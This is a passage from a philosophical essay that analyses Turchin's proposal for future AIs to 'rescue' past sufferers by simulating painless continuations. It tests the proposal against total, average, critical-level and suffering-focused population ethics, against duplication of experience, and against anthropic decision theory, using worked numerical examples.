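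The same reasoning works for larger numbers. Suppose the surviving records fit $M$ equally likely candidates for the woman in the fire, and that AIs in $N$ universes have those records. Each candidate is the woman who really burned in about $N/M$ universes. If every AI picks $K$ candidates at random and creates a painless continuation for each, every candidate receives about $NK/M$ continuations. The number per woman who burned is then

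$$\frac{NK/M}{N/M} = K.$$

So each AI has to create only $K$ minds, though it will probably miss the woman from its own history and must rely on the others to rescue her. No signal can pass between the AIs, so each has to predict that similar AIs elsewhere will see the same problem and do their share. Turchin calls this *acausal* cooperation. He thinks the AIs could make up for some defectors by creating extra minds.

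A reader called MakoYass objected that people are products of the lives they have led. An AI that filled in a mind at random would mostly produce people who could never have existed, with inconsistent memories or skills they had never practised. To get the proportions right, it would have to simulate real human histories, which might take billions of stars. Turchin replied that the AI could randomize the life instead of the mind. It would simulate one history that fits the records and let quantum events settle whatever the records leave open, so that AIs in other branches would produce the alternatives. He guessed that this would take less than a thousand years and a small fraction of one star's energy.

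### How much computation it would take

Turchin's estimates of the cost vary widely because they cover different tasks. In the paper, each moment of suffering requires 1,000 full lives. In an online discussion he uses a lower figure of 100 life histories for every second. Ten minutes of agony in a fire would then require

$$600 \times 100 = 60{,}000$$

histories. He rounds this up to $10^5$ a person and multiplies it by ten billion people, which gives $10^{15}$ simulations. He thinks a single Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that collects all of a star's energy, could power them. With 1,000 lives for each second, the woman alone would need 600,000, and ten billion people with ten minutes of agony each would need $6 \times 10^{15}$.

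These totals apply only if the AI knows whom to rescue, and they leave out animals, which Turchin also hopes to help. He estimates that if gigabytes of information about a person were missing, about $10^{10^9}$ random generators would be needed across all universes. In the abstract of his paper, he says that the AIs would have to turn most of the available matter in their universes into computers, partly to stay ahead of malevolent AIs.

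He suggests several ways to save computation:

- The AI could ignore pain that is bearable. For Turchin, pain is unbearable when its strength, its length and the expectation that it won't end would make suicide a rational choice. Burning meets this standard, but childbirth and a night of toothache don't.
- It could skip some moments. If the woman could bear two seconds of burning at a time, the AI could start from every second moment and halve the work.
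- It could merge the rescued copies once they were safe.
- It could make fewer copies. With just one painless continuation at each step, a sufferer has a one-half chance of escaping each time. After ten steps, Turchin calculates, her chance of still being in the original timeline is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024.

The last figure depends on multiplying the chances step by step. Counting the minds in existence after ten steps would instead give ten rescued copies and one original, for a figure of 1 in 11.

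### Ann's ten seconds

To compare the versions, suppose Ann is in agony for ten seconds and then dies. Each second has a welfare of −10 for her, and the calculation leaves out the rest of her life. Long afterwards, a friendly AI creates 1,000 painless continuations of her first second of agony. Each continuation has a total welfare of +50 from its creation onwards.

In the first version, the AI must also copy the painful second, so each of the 1,000 copies feels one second at −10 before its continuation begins. In the revised version, the continuations remember that second but nobody feels it again. The table also includes the variant that starts just before the pain, with the same invented value for each continuation.

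| Version | Ann's own agony | Pain the copies feel | Painless continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the painful second | 10 seconds at −10 | 1,000 seconds at −10 | 1,000 at +50 |
| Copy the next moment | 10 seconds at −10 | none | 1,000 at +50, which remember one second of pain |
| Start before the pain | 10 seconds at −10 | none | 1,000 at +50, which remember no pain |

In the revised version, 1,001 moments contain a memory of Ann's first second of agony as the immediately preceding moment. One is her own next second of agony, and the other 1,000 are painless. The AI acts only once in this example to keep the numbers small. Turchin's full algorithm would repeat the procedure after every painful second, which would give Ann 10,000 continuations in all.

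## The total view: why copies do not lower the sum of suffering

Ann's ten seconds of agony count as −100 whether the AI carries out any version of the proposal or does nothing. On the total view, its options differ only in what it adds afterwards. The last row of the table is a plan unrelated to Ann, in which the AI creates 1,000 strangers with lives at +50.

| Option | Ann's agony | What the AI adds | Total |
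|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Copy the painful second | −100 | 1,000 × (−10 + 50) = 40,000 | 39,900 |
| Copy the next moment | −100 | 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 | 49,900 |
| Create 1,000 happy strangers | −100 | 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 | 49,900 |

Both versions of Turchin's proposal are much better than doing nothing because they add good lives, but neither reduces suffering. The pain alone totals −100 if the AI does nothing, −100 under the revised version and −10,100 under the first version, in which 1,000 copies each go through a second at −10. If the AI copied all ten of Ann's seconds, the pain would total −100,100, the thousandfold increase Turchin conceded.

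A commenter on *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty* argues that the plan does no good on the total view because it can't reduce the number of suffering moments. That conclusion is too strong, since the total view also counts the happy moments the plan adds. The difficulty for Turchin is that creating happy moments for strangers would add just as much to the total as creating them for copies of past sufferers.

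### Why the dead drop out of the comparison

The past cancels out on any view that is *separable*. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds*, define this property for two populations, $X$ and $Y$, either of which might exist alongside a background population $Z$. If $\succ$ means "is better than", a view is separable when

$$X + Z \succ Y + Z \iff X \succ Y.$$

The background population could include Ann, the woman in the fire and every dinosaur. The total view, unlike the average view, is separable, so an AI that follows it can decide what to do next without knowing how much any of them suffered.

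Separability may seem a strong assumption. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) starts from a weaker axiom, *independence of the utilities of the dead*. Under this axiom, how well past lives went should not affect which of two histories is better if those lives are over in both histories and have the same birth dates, lengths and lifetime welfare in both.

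The axiom seems to leave open whether the welfare of living people matters when the choice doesn't affect them. But Blackorby and colleagues prove that it doesn't matter either, if two histories are equally good whenever everyone has the same lifetime welfare in both. The proof works by moving people around in time:

1. Take some people whose lifetime welfare is the same in both histories, such as farmers alive today whom the AI's choice won't affect.
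2. Move the farmers' lives to the distant past in both histories. Nobody's lifetime welfare changes, so each altered history is exactly as good as the original.
3. The farmers now die before anyone else is born, so by the axiom their welfare doesn't affect the ranking of the altered histories.
4. The original histories have the same ranking as the altered ones, so the farmers' welfare doesn't affect that ranking either.

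For populations of a fixed size, a few further conditions, such as impartiality between people, leave only rankings that add up everyone's welfare, perhaps after adjusting each person's figure by a fixed rule. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert, 1995) uses a version of the axiom to reach a similar result when the number of people varies.

Anyone who thinks that Ann's agony should affect what the AI does for strangers has to reject the axiom. They might reject it because they feel that a happy ending matters more when a history begins horribly, but a thousand happy strangers would provide a happy ending too.

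The axiom applies only to people who are dead in both histories. If the AI's continuations really are Ann, her life is over only if the AI does nothing, so the axiom doesn't cover her. This makes no difference on the total view, because adding 50,000 to Ann's life raises the sum as much as adding 1,000 new lives at +50. It can make a difference on views that adjust each person's figure before adding.

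### The cost of resembling someone who suffered

Let $F$ be the set of all futures that the AI could bring about with its resources, and let $R$ be the smaller set in which every new life continues the experience of a past sufferer. Every future in $R$ is also in $F$, so

$$\max_{x \in R} V(x) \leq \max_{x \in F} V(x).$$

By any standard of value $V$, the best rescue can't be better than the best thing the AI could do. But on the total view, resemblance to Ann has no value in itself, so the best future would be a rescue only by coincidence.

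Making the new minds resemble Ann also takes computing power. The AI must work out or guess what she was like, give each new mind her memories of agony, and then treat those memories. If this takes a fifth of the project's computing power, the AI could instead support 1,250 strangers at +50, for a total of 62,400 rather than 49,900.

The continuations may also be less happy than the strangers. One commenter points out that the AI could give a stranger a high level of welfare from the start, while a continuation would start in pain and improve gradually. The commenter adds that this disadvantage would disappear if a mind could go straight from agony to bliss and still be the same person.

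Turchin recognizes that resurrecting the dead would take resources that could be used for something else. He worries that AIs might fill the universe with simulations intended to resurrect every ant that ever lived, and suggests that they limit the resources they use or choose at random which AIs will take part. On the total view, a limit doesn't solve the problem if each rescue takes about as many resources, and does about as much good, as the last. In that case, an AI has no reason to stop at the limit if rescues are the best use of a star's energy, and no reason to start otherwise.

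### The joy of rescue and other benefits

Turchin replies that the moment when the pain disappears would be the happiest moment possible for someone in agony, as if an angel told a cancer patient that her disease was cured. Suppose this joy adds 5 to each continuation. The revised version then totals 54,900, which is 5,000 more than the total for the strangers.

A critic answers that the AI can give the same joy to anyone. If the best life includes the belief that one has just escaped from suffering, the AI can create strangers who believe this, and they will be at +55 too. The critic calls the relation to a historical sufferer "irrelevant and inefficient".

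Turchin could object that the strangers would be deceived. They would remember an agony that never happened to them, and on some accounts of welfare a life based on an illusion is worse. Blackorby and colleagues, for example, count understanding as a part of well-being, alongside pleasure and the absence of pain. A real rescue might then be better than an imaginary one. But the copies of Ann have this advantage only if they really are Ann, since otherwise they are deceived too. And an AI this powerful could presumably give strangers other great joys that don't depend on a false memory.

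Turchin also expects his scheme to deter malevolent AIs, because they would know that a benevolent AI could punish them and take away their victims. Less future torture would be a real gain on the total view. The same critic doubts that any general strategy could deter systems with so many possible goals. Turchin thinks that a benevolent AI could predict the main types of malevolent AI by simulating the worlds where they are likely to appear. Even if he is right, deterrence is a reason to rescue the victims of malevolent AIs but not the victims of house fires, which threats can't prevent.

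Another commenter suggests that the scheme is meant to comfort people who are suffering now, because they could expect their situation to improve. But the comfort comes from believing in the scheme, so the scheme can't have comforted anyone who died before Turchin thought of it. A critic adds that the scheme would give the copies reason to fear that things might get worse, when the AI could have given them lives with nothing to fear.

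### Whether very brief pain counts for less

Turchin's suggestion that very short pains should count for less would help the first version of his proposal, in which each copy is in agony only for a moment. Let $d$ be the fraction of a copy's one-second pain that still counts. The total for the first version is then

$$-100 + 1{,}000\,(50 - 10d).$$

The total is 39,900 if the pain counts in full ($d = 1$) and 49,900 if it doesn't count at all ($d = 0$). So the discount can at most make the first version as good as the revised one. It doesn't change Ann's −100, because she was in agony for ten seconds without a break.

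The discount is also hard to justify, since the copies don't know their pain is about to end. A copy of Ann's fifth second feels exactly what Ann felt, so if that second counts in full for Ann, it should count in full for the copy. Discounting both would be absurd, because Ann's agony consists entirely of short moments, and if none of them counted, her agony wouldn't count either.

Measuring pain in subjective time rather than clock time doesn't make copies lower the sum of suffering either. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen suggests that digital minds could experience far more subjective time than humans do. But a copied second feels exactly as long as the original, so it should get the same weight on either measure.

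### Whether exact copies add experience

The calculations so far assume that 1,000 copies of a painful second contain 1,000 times as much pain as one. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether this is true. He imagines two atom-for-atom identical brains in the same conscious state. *Duplication* is the thesis that there are two identical experiences, one for each brain. *Unification* is the thesis that there is only one experience, which both brains produce. Bostrom sets aside the question of whether there are one or two people.

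If Unification is true, the first version of Turchin's proposal adds no pain, because each copied second is the same experience as Ann's own. But identical happy copies also count only once. The AI could avoid this by making their lives different from the start, for example by giving each copy a different view from her window.

| Option | Duplication | Unification, identical happy lives | Unification, different happy lives |
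|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Copy the painful second | 39,900 | −50 | 49,900 |
| Copy the next moment | 49,900 | −50 | 49,900 |
| Create 1,000 happy strangers | 49,900 | −50 | 49,900 |

Unification therefore removes the total view's objection to the added pain, but it gives Turchin's scheme no advantage over the strangers. The scheme also relies on painless continuations outnumbering painful ones. If the 1,000 painless next moments were identical, unification would make them a single experience, and Ann would have only one painless continuation to set against her next second of pain.

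Under Duplication, on the other hand, it would be expensive to merge the rescued copies, as Turchin proposes in order to save computation. Suppose each copy enjoys 5 of her 50 units of welfare before the merger, and a single merged person then enjoys the other 45. The AI adds only

$$1{,}000 \times 5 + 45 = 5{,}045$$

instead of 50,000. On the total view, merging makes sense only if the AI can use the computation it saves to do more good elsewhere.

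Bostrom argues for Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so pain would be no reason to object to the copying. Torturing someone would also cause no new pain if an exact copy of the victim's brain state already existed somewhere. Bostrom notes that the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere. If Unification were also true, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would exist whatever anyone did.

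His second argument concerns evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments will read 3.1 instead. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence because, if that is the true temperature, far more observers will read 2.7 than 3.1. But on Unification, each exact experience exists only once, however many observers have it. Correct readings would then be no more common than mistaken ones, and it would be hard to explain how anyone learns about the universe by observing it.

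The only defender of Unification Bostrom could find was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap them piece by piece until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of the brains, you finish at the other end, even though there is no point at which you move there. Zuboff infers that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this raises an interesting question about personal identity but isn't evidence against Duplication, because there are two brains on the table at every stage and each can have its own experience.

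Bostrom's argument about an infinite universe is especially awkward for Turchin, who assumes that everything possible exists. If Unification is also true, the painless continuations of Ann's agony already exist, and the AI can't add to them. It could help her only by somehow making an existing experience count for more. If Turchin accepts Duplication instead, the AI can add continuations, but the first version of his proposal adds real pain.

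Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively apply Duplication to software in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They suggest that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal.

It isn't always obvious what counts as a second run. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire of a conscious computer lengthwise, until there are two computers running the same program. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of each wire doesn't add an experience, and neither does moving the halves apart once they are insulated from each other. He concludes that the second experience appears when the insulation goes in, because only then could each half respond independently if its inputs were different. He also argues, from cases of unreliable parts and partial copies, that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. So an AI that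 ran 1,000 Anns on shared circuits to save energy might produce far fewer than 1,000 experiences.

### If suffering counts for more than happiness

On the total view, the happiness of the copies in the first version more than makes up for their 1,000 seconds of agony. Many people who care about suffering would reject this trade. They might hold one of the following views:

- Suffering has extra weight. A moment of pain at −10 might count as −100, for example.
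- Only suffering counts, so happiness adds nothing to the value of an outcome.
- No amount of happiness can offset extreme suffering. An outcome with less extreme suffering is always better, and happiness matters only when the amounts are equal.

The next table shows how much better or worse each option is than doing nothing, assuming that Duplication is true and that a second of Ann's agony is extreme suffering.

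| View | Copy the painful second | Copy the next moment | 1,000 happy strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | +40,000 | +50,000 | +50,000 |
| Painful moments count tenfold | −50,000 | +50,000 | +50,000 |
| Only suffering counts | −10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Happiness can't offset agony | worse | better | better |

The first version is wrong under all three suffering-focused views. If only suffering counts, the revised version makes no difference, since it neither adds nor removes pain. Under the other two views, the revised version is good, but the option with the strangers is just as good.

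If we give pain extra weight, so that each painful moment counts $w$ times, the first version changes the total by $50{,}000 - 10{,}000w$. It is then worse than doing nothing only if $w$ is greater than 5.

The result also depends on whether the extra weight applies to bad moments or to bad lives. Blackorby and colleagues describe a form of utilitarianism that gives extra weight to negative *lifetime* welfare. Each copy in the first version has a life at +40, which is positive despite its terrible first second, so it gets no extra weight. The first version is therefore good by this principle.

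Giving extra weight to bad lives can also favour rescuing Ann over helping strangers, provided that the copy is Ann. Suppose her whole life is worth −100 and negative lives count tenfold, so that hers contributes −1,000 to the total. One continuation at +50 would raise her life to −50 and its contribution to −500, a gain of 500, whereas a stranger at +50 would add only 50. A second continuation would raise her life to zero and add another 500. After that, her life is no longer bad, so a further +50 would add no more than a stranger's. This view could therefore justify rescuing Ann, but it gives no reason to create a thousand copies of her.

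If happiness can't offset agony, a small risk of agony can rule out the revised version. The AI has to create minds that remember agony without putting anyone through it. Suppose each copy has a one in a thousand chance of feeling a second of real agony. With 1,000 copies, the expected result is one such second. On the total view, this subtracts 10 from 50,000, so the AI should still go ahead. Someone who thinks no happiness can offset even a small chance of extreme suffering would prefer the AI to do nothing.

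They could avoid this conclusion by saying that a single second of agony is too short to count as extreme. But then the copied seconds in the first version might be too short as well. Anyone who sets a limit based on duration would have to explain why the same experience is extreme in Ann's life but not in a copy's.

### Critical levels

*Critical-level* views are stricter than the total view about adding people. On the simplest version, the value of an outcome with $n$ people is

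$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - \alpha),$$

where $u_i$ is the lifetime welfare of person $i$ and $\alpha$ is the critical level. Adding a person makes the outcome better only if her welfare is above $\alpha$. When $\alpha = 0$, this is the total view.

People usually choose a higher level to avoid what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. On the total view, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one in which everybody flourishes. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) find this unacceptable in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life* and recommend a positive critical level.

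Suppose that the copies are new people. The first version then adds $1{,}000(40 - \alpha)$ and the revised version adds $1{,}000(50 - \alpha)$, so the verdict depends on $\alpha$:

| Critical level | Copy the painful second | Copy the next moment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +20,000 | +30,000 |
| 45 | −5,000 | +5,000 |
| 50 | −10,000 | 0 |
| 60 | −20,000 | −10,000 |

A thousand strangers at +50 would have the same value as the revised version in every row. With a critical level of 45, the first version is bad and the revised one is good, but the copied pain matters only because it lowers each copy's lifetime welfare below that level, so a thousand painless lives at +40 would be just as bad.

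High critical levels also have the unattractive implication that adding a miserable life can be better than adding several mildly good ones. With a critical level of 45, adding one person at −10 lowers the total by 55, while adding ten people at +35 lowers it by 100, so the AI should prefer to create the one miserable person. Tarsney and Thomas mention that positive critical levels arguably have worse drawbacks than the repugnant conclusion they are meant to avoid.

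The critical level applies to whole lives, not to periods within them. Blackorby and colleagues give an example with a critical level of 2. If one person exists at +4, adding a second at +1 lowers the total from 2 to 1, so it would be better not to create her. But if she already exists, killing her would reduce her lifetime welfare to 0 and lower the total from 1 to 0. Killing her would not change the number of people who ever live, so the AI would gain nothing by ending a life below the critical level.

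Under the same rule, it matters whether a continuation is a new person or more of Ann's life. With a critical level of 60, creating 1,000 new people at +50 makes the outcome worse by 10,000. If all 1,000 continuations are Ann, the AI has added 50,000 to an existing life, and the outcome is better by that full amount.

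## The individual observer's view: shares of experience and expectations

Turchin can grant that copies don't lower the sum of suffering and still claim that they help Ann. When her first second of agony ends, she wants to know what the next second will be like, not how much welfare the universe contains. Turchin thinks that if the AI has made 1,000 painless continuations of that first second, she should be almost certain that the pain is about to stop.

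To put a number on her prospects, give every continuation of a moment the same weight and average what lies ahead in each. In the original history Ann has nine more seconds at −10 ahead of her, and each of the AI's continuations is worth +50. If the AI makes $N$ of them after her first second, her expectation is

$$E(N) = \frac{-90 + 50N}{N + 1}.$$

This is −90 with no copies, −20 with one, and about +49.9 with 1,000. Ann's own ten seconds of agony are the same in each case.

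The number could be a *share*, the proportion of what follows Ann's first second that is good. A historian could work this out centuries later, but we would need to argue that proportions matter morally. The number could instead be a *forecast*, Ann's own best guess about what will happen to her. In that case, we would need to argue that the copies' experiences are among the things that could happen to her.

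### Averaging over everyone and averaging over Ann

The average view doesn't favour Ann's copies, even though it seems to support dilution because adding happy people makes the unhappy ones a smaller part of the whole. Suppose 100 people have ever lived, with 99 of them at +10 and Ann at −100, if we treat her ten seconds as her whole life.

| What the AI does | Average over all people | Average over what follows Ann's first second |
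|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.9 | −90 |
| Makes one continuation of Ann | 9.3 | −20 |
| Makes 1,000 continuations of Ann | 46.3 | +49.9 |
| Makes 1,000 strangers at +50 | 46.3 | −90 |

The middle column counts each continuation as a new person. If all 1,000 are Ann, the average over people rises to 508.9, because the same welfare is divided among 100 people instead of 1,100. But 1,000 continuations of a contented farmer would also raise it to 508.9. On the average view, it is better to add good experiences to an existing life whether or not that life contained any agony.

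Ann's copies and the strangers differ only in the last column. Turchin gets the result he wants only if he averages over the continuations of a single moment in a single life.

### The ancient Egyptians

The average view makes the value of a new life depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) traces this objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981 and the Egyptian example to Parfit in 1984.

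Thomas Hurka gives an extreme case in *Average Utilitarianisms*. Everyone so far has had 100,000 units of happiness, but the climate has changed, winter has disappeared, and from now on people will have only 90,000. The best lives today contain about 1,000. On the average view, these people should nevertheless stop having children and let humanity die out.

An AI that looked back on a terrible history would face the opposite problem. If 100 people had lived at −20 on average, adding someone at −10 would raise the average to about −19.9. On the average view, the AI could therefore improve the world by creating miserable people, as long as they were less miserable than average. The difficulty remains when the past is good. In an example from Tarsney and colleagues, ten people live at +10. Adding one person at −1 gives an average of 9, while adding two people at +1 gives 8.5, so on the average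 view it is better to add the one bad life than the two mildly good ones.

In *The Sum of Averages*, Grill (2023) tries to keep the attractive idea behind averages, that the number of future people isn't very important so long as there are enough of them for rich and varied lives. He proposes averaging within each generation and then adding the averages. The Egyptians belong to a different generation from today's children, so their happiness makes no difference, and an AI could leave the dinosaurs out of its calculations too.

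Tarsney and colleagues reply that being born at about the same time is no better a reason to count someone. A woman in ancient Mesoamerica had no way of knowing how the Egyptians across the Atlantic were doing, and their welfare was as irrelevant to whether she should have a child as it is to us. They also show that Grill's rule can approve of a change that is worse for everybody. Outcome B differs from outcome A in that Jo is born a generation later and all three people lose one unit of welfare:

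| | Earlier generation | Later generation | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | Jo at 21, Kay at 31 (average 26) | Ian at 11 | 37 |
| Outcome B | Kay at 30 | Ian at 10, Jo at 20 (average 15) | 45 |

Jo was below average in the earlier generation and is above average in the later one, so her move raises both figures.

Averaging over only Ann's continuations excludes the Egyptians, but a smaller version of the problem remains within her own life. Suppose the AI has already made 1,000 continuations at +50 and could make another 1,000 at +30. The new continuations would be happy and harm nobody, but they would lower Ann's expectation from 49.9 to 39.9, so on this measure the AI should not create them. This may be less absurd than the Egyptian case. Tarsney and colleagues allow that other people's welfare can matter when a new person would have a morally significant relation to them,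 such as belonging to the same community. Sharing Ann's past might be such a relation.

The measure's implication for ordinary pain relief is harder to accept. Suppose a doctor reaches Ann after her first second and can stop the other nine. If there will be no copies, he raises her expectation from −90 to 0. If there will be 1,000 copies, he raises it only from 49.86 to 49.95. A doctor who cared only about this number would have little reason to treat her in the second case.

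### Counting each perspective once

Tim Chan, who researches how utilitarians should treat identical copies, has recently been working on a view that centers on future experience and might avoid this result. *What if exact copies don’t matter but future experiences still do?* starts from two premises. The first is that the value of an experience doesn't grow with the number of exact copies of it, because extra copies add nothing from the inside. The second is that each kind of experience matters both for how it feels and for what it is likely to lead to. The feeling itself is fixed, so an AI can help someone in pain only by changing what comes next.

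Chan calls the resulting view *Markov utilitarianism*. Let $r(t)$ be how good or bad it feels to be in an experience of type $t$, and let $P(t \to t')$ be the chance of going on from it to an experience of type $t'$. Then

$$V(t) = r(t) + \gamma \sum_{t'} P(t \to t')\, V(t'), \qquad U = \sum_t V(t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on the future, and $\gamma = 1$ means no discount. $V(t)$ is the value of a perspective, and $U$ adds up the values of all the different perspectives, each counted once. The first formula is the Bellman equation, which computer scientists use to say how valuable it is for a learning program to be in a given state.

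The number of copies still matters. In *Tim Chan's Shortform*, Chan sets the chance of each continuation according to its share of all continuations of the same moment. This supports Turchin's proposal better than Unification does, because 1,000 identical moments of relief make relief 1,000 times as likely as the next second of pain.

With $\gamma = 1$ and no copies, Ann's ten seconds have values of −100, −90 and so on up to −10, because each includes all the pain that follows it. The total is −550. The next table shows how this total changes, leaving out the value of the new people's own perspectives.

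| What the AI does | Sum over Ann's ten seconds |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or creates any number of strangers | −550 |
| 1,000 continuations of her first second only | about −410 |
| One continuation of each second (10 in all) | about +320 |
| 1,000 continuations of each second (10,000 in all) | about +400 |

Copying only the first second helps little, because the other nine seconds are also perspectives and their prospects stay as bad as before. Making one continuation of every second achieves most of the possible benefit. The other 9,990 continuations add only about 80 to Ann's sum, so an AI that accepted this view would have little reason to make a thousand copies unless it feared that a malevolent AI would make more.

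Whether the view favours Ann over strangers depends on the size of the world. In a small world, happy strangers add new perspectives to $U$, just as her continuations do, and her advantage is limited to the differences in the table. Chan puts the chance that the world is small in this sense at 30%. In a large enough world, every possible experience already occurs somewhere, so creating happy strangers adds nothing, but creating a continuation of Ann's agony still makes relief more likely to follow it. If this view is right and the world is that large, a new mind is worth creating because it resembles someone who suffered, which is not the case on the total view.

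The same assumptions again give the doctor little reason to stop Ann's pain. In a small world he has good reason to stop it even if the AI will make 1,000 continuations of her first second, because the nine seconds he prevents would have counted for −450. In a large world those nine seconds occur somewhere whatever he does. He can only make them less likely to follow the first second, which is again worth about 0.09. So the version of Chan's view that most favours the rescue gives very little weight to preventing pain that a rescue will follow anyway.

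Chan's sum also has the unusual feature of counting later experiences more often than earlier ones. A bad moment at −10 followed by a good one at +10 totals +10, while the reverse order totals −10. Chan accepts this as the result of giving every perspective's future equal weight, though it means Ann's tenth second of agony counts ten times and her first only once.

The main argument for the view concerns merging minds. Suppose someone merged everybody into a single mind that then suffers terribly. Chan points out that a utilitarian who adds up experiences would count this the same as sending one person to hell. If each person's future counts, the merger is a disaster for all of them. By the same reasoning, Turchin's happy mergers require fewer resources. When 1,000 rescued copies of Ann merge, each can still look forward to the merged person's happiness, so her expectation stays at about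 +49.9.

### The prisoner in the fortress

In all these calculations, Ann's next experience could be that of one of the AI's minds. Turchin allows this because of the self-sampling assumption, which also leads him to say that the prisoner in the fortress should be 99.9% confident of being one of the 1,000 copies in safety.

A critic replied that Turchin would only have made 1,000 grateful new people, while the original would certainly be executed. Turchin answered that anyone who says this has to reject self-sampling and the view that identity consists in information. The critic thought it much stranger to suppose that consciousness can move between bodies. Turchin said that it doesn't have to move, just as when there is water in two bottles and someone destroys one, the water is still there in the other.

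The two of them are partly addressing different questions. If the prisoner can't tell which of the 1,001 he is, he can reasonably be 99.9% confident that he is safe, but the man in the fortress will be wrong. Turchin himself gives a similar example in which 100 copies of a person wake in closed boxes, 99 of them red on the outside and one green. Each should bet that his box is red. Adding 900 more red boxes would raise the confidence of the man in the green box from 99% to 99.9% without changing the colour of his box. Similarly, adding more copies in safety makes the man in the fortress more confident that he is safe but doesn't reduce the danger he is in.

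Turchin's revised proposal differs because the copies begin one second later. Just before the execution, the prisoner knows that he is in the fortress, and he could also know that 1,000 continuations of him will wake up elsewhere. He then seems to have nothing left to be uncertain about in his surroundings. If he still asks what he will experience next, he is asking which of these minds will be him, and he can't use self-sampling to answer that without first accepting a theory of identity on which all of them are candidates.

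### Bets and what the bettor cares about

Turchin says that if he had 60,000 futures in which he escaped a bad outcome, he could bet on escaping at matching odds. Whether this is a good bet depends on whose winnings count, so people who agree on all the facts can still value it differently. Suppose the prisoner can buy a ticket that pays a dollar to anyone who wakes up safe, and all 1,001 successors bear the same cost under the same terms. If he cares about them equally, he should pay up to 99.9 cents. If he cares only about the man who stays in the fortress, he should pay nothing, because that man always loses.

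Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, builds a general theory on this point. One of his examples is a machine that tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Philosophers disagree about what someone who wakes up in one of the rooms should think about the coin:

- *Halfers* use the self-sampling assumption. The person knew all along that somebody would wake up, so the chance of tails is still 1/2.
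- *Thirders* use the *self-indication assumption*, the rule that one should reason as if one were drawn at random from all the observers who might exist. Two of the three possible awakenings follow tails, so the chance of tails is 2/3.

Armstrong argues that nobody needs to settle this in order to act. It is enough to know the chance of each toss as an outsider would judge it, to know that identical people will choose alike, and to know what they care about. Suppose everyone who wakes up can buy a ticket for $x$ that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. If they want the largest total, and nobody else exists, the expected gain is

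$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2(1 - x) = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}x,$$

so they should pay up to 2/3. If they want the highest average, the two winners after tails count no more than one would, the expected gain is $\tfrac{1}{2} - x$, and they should pay up to 1/2. Total utilitarians therefore bet like thirders and average utilitarians like halfers.

The difference is much larger in Ann's case, because she has no idea whether a friendly AI will ever exist. Suppose the chance is 1%, and that if the AI exists it will make 1,000 painless continuations of her first second. Offer Ann and all her continuations a ticket that pays 1 to anyone whose pain has stopped. To someone who adds up the winnings, the ticket is worth

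$$\frac{0.01 \times 1{,}000}{0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 0.91,$$

and to someone who averages them it is worth about 0.01. They agree that the AI will probably never exist, but one of them acts as if Ann's relief were 91% likely and the other as if it were 1% likely.

Turchin remarks that the self-indication assumption doesn't seem to conflict with his reasoning, which is right if the copies are certain to exist. If they aren't, the assumption makes his scheme look far better than self-sampling does. It would also let him improve Ann's prospects just by promising more copies. With a million copies instead of a thousand, the 91% would become 99.99%, even though there would be no better evidence that the AI will exist.

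On Armstrong's approach, a probability of 0.999 can't be what makes the rescue worthwhile. An AI has to decide first whether it values the sum of what Ann's continuations experience, their average, or only what happens to the original. Turchin replies that a person in agony has almost no choices and no mental energy left to be an altruist. She wants her own pain to stop, and he notes that many cancer treatments have worse odds than his scheme. But that wish doesn't settle the matter, because Armstrong distinguishes psychological from physical selfishness, and the two lead to different decisions. Ann should want the copies if she cares about whoever has her memories, but they are no use to her if she cares about the woman with her body.

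### One copy a second

How the weights are assigned matters even more when the AI copies someone repeatedly. Turchin assumes one painless copy a second and halves the chance assigned to the sufferer at each step, which gives his figure of 1 in 1,024. This method quickly diverges from a simple count of minds as the copying continues.

| Copies made so far | Halving at each step | Counting minds at the end |
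|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |

If the AI copied everyone at each step, including the copies, ten steps would produce 1,023 copies and both methods would give the original a 1 in 1,024 chance. Turchin wants the same odds from only ten copies, which requires weighting the copies very unequally. The halving rule gives the first copy half of the total weight and the last copy 1/1,024, even though both may be equally happy and remember the pain equally well. If the AI instead made all ten copies at once, the original would have a 1 in 11 chance on either method. It is hard to believe that making the same ten copies one at a time over ten seconds would be 93 times as effective, as the halving rule implies.

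Counting minds at the end also has a problem, because it contradicts the sufferer's own step-by-step forecasts. Before the first copying, she should think she has a 1 in 2 chance of remaining the original. If she does remain the original, she should think the same before the second copying. Under the ordinary rules of probability, she should multiply the two chances to get 1 in 4, but counting gives 1 in 3.

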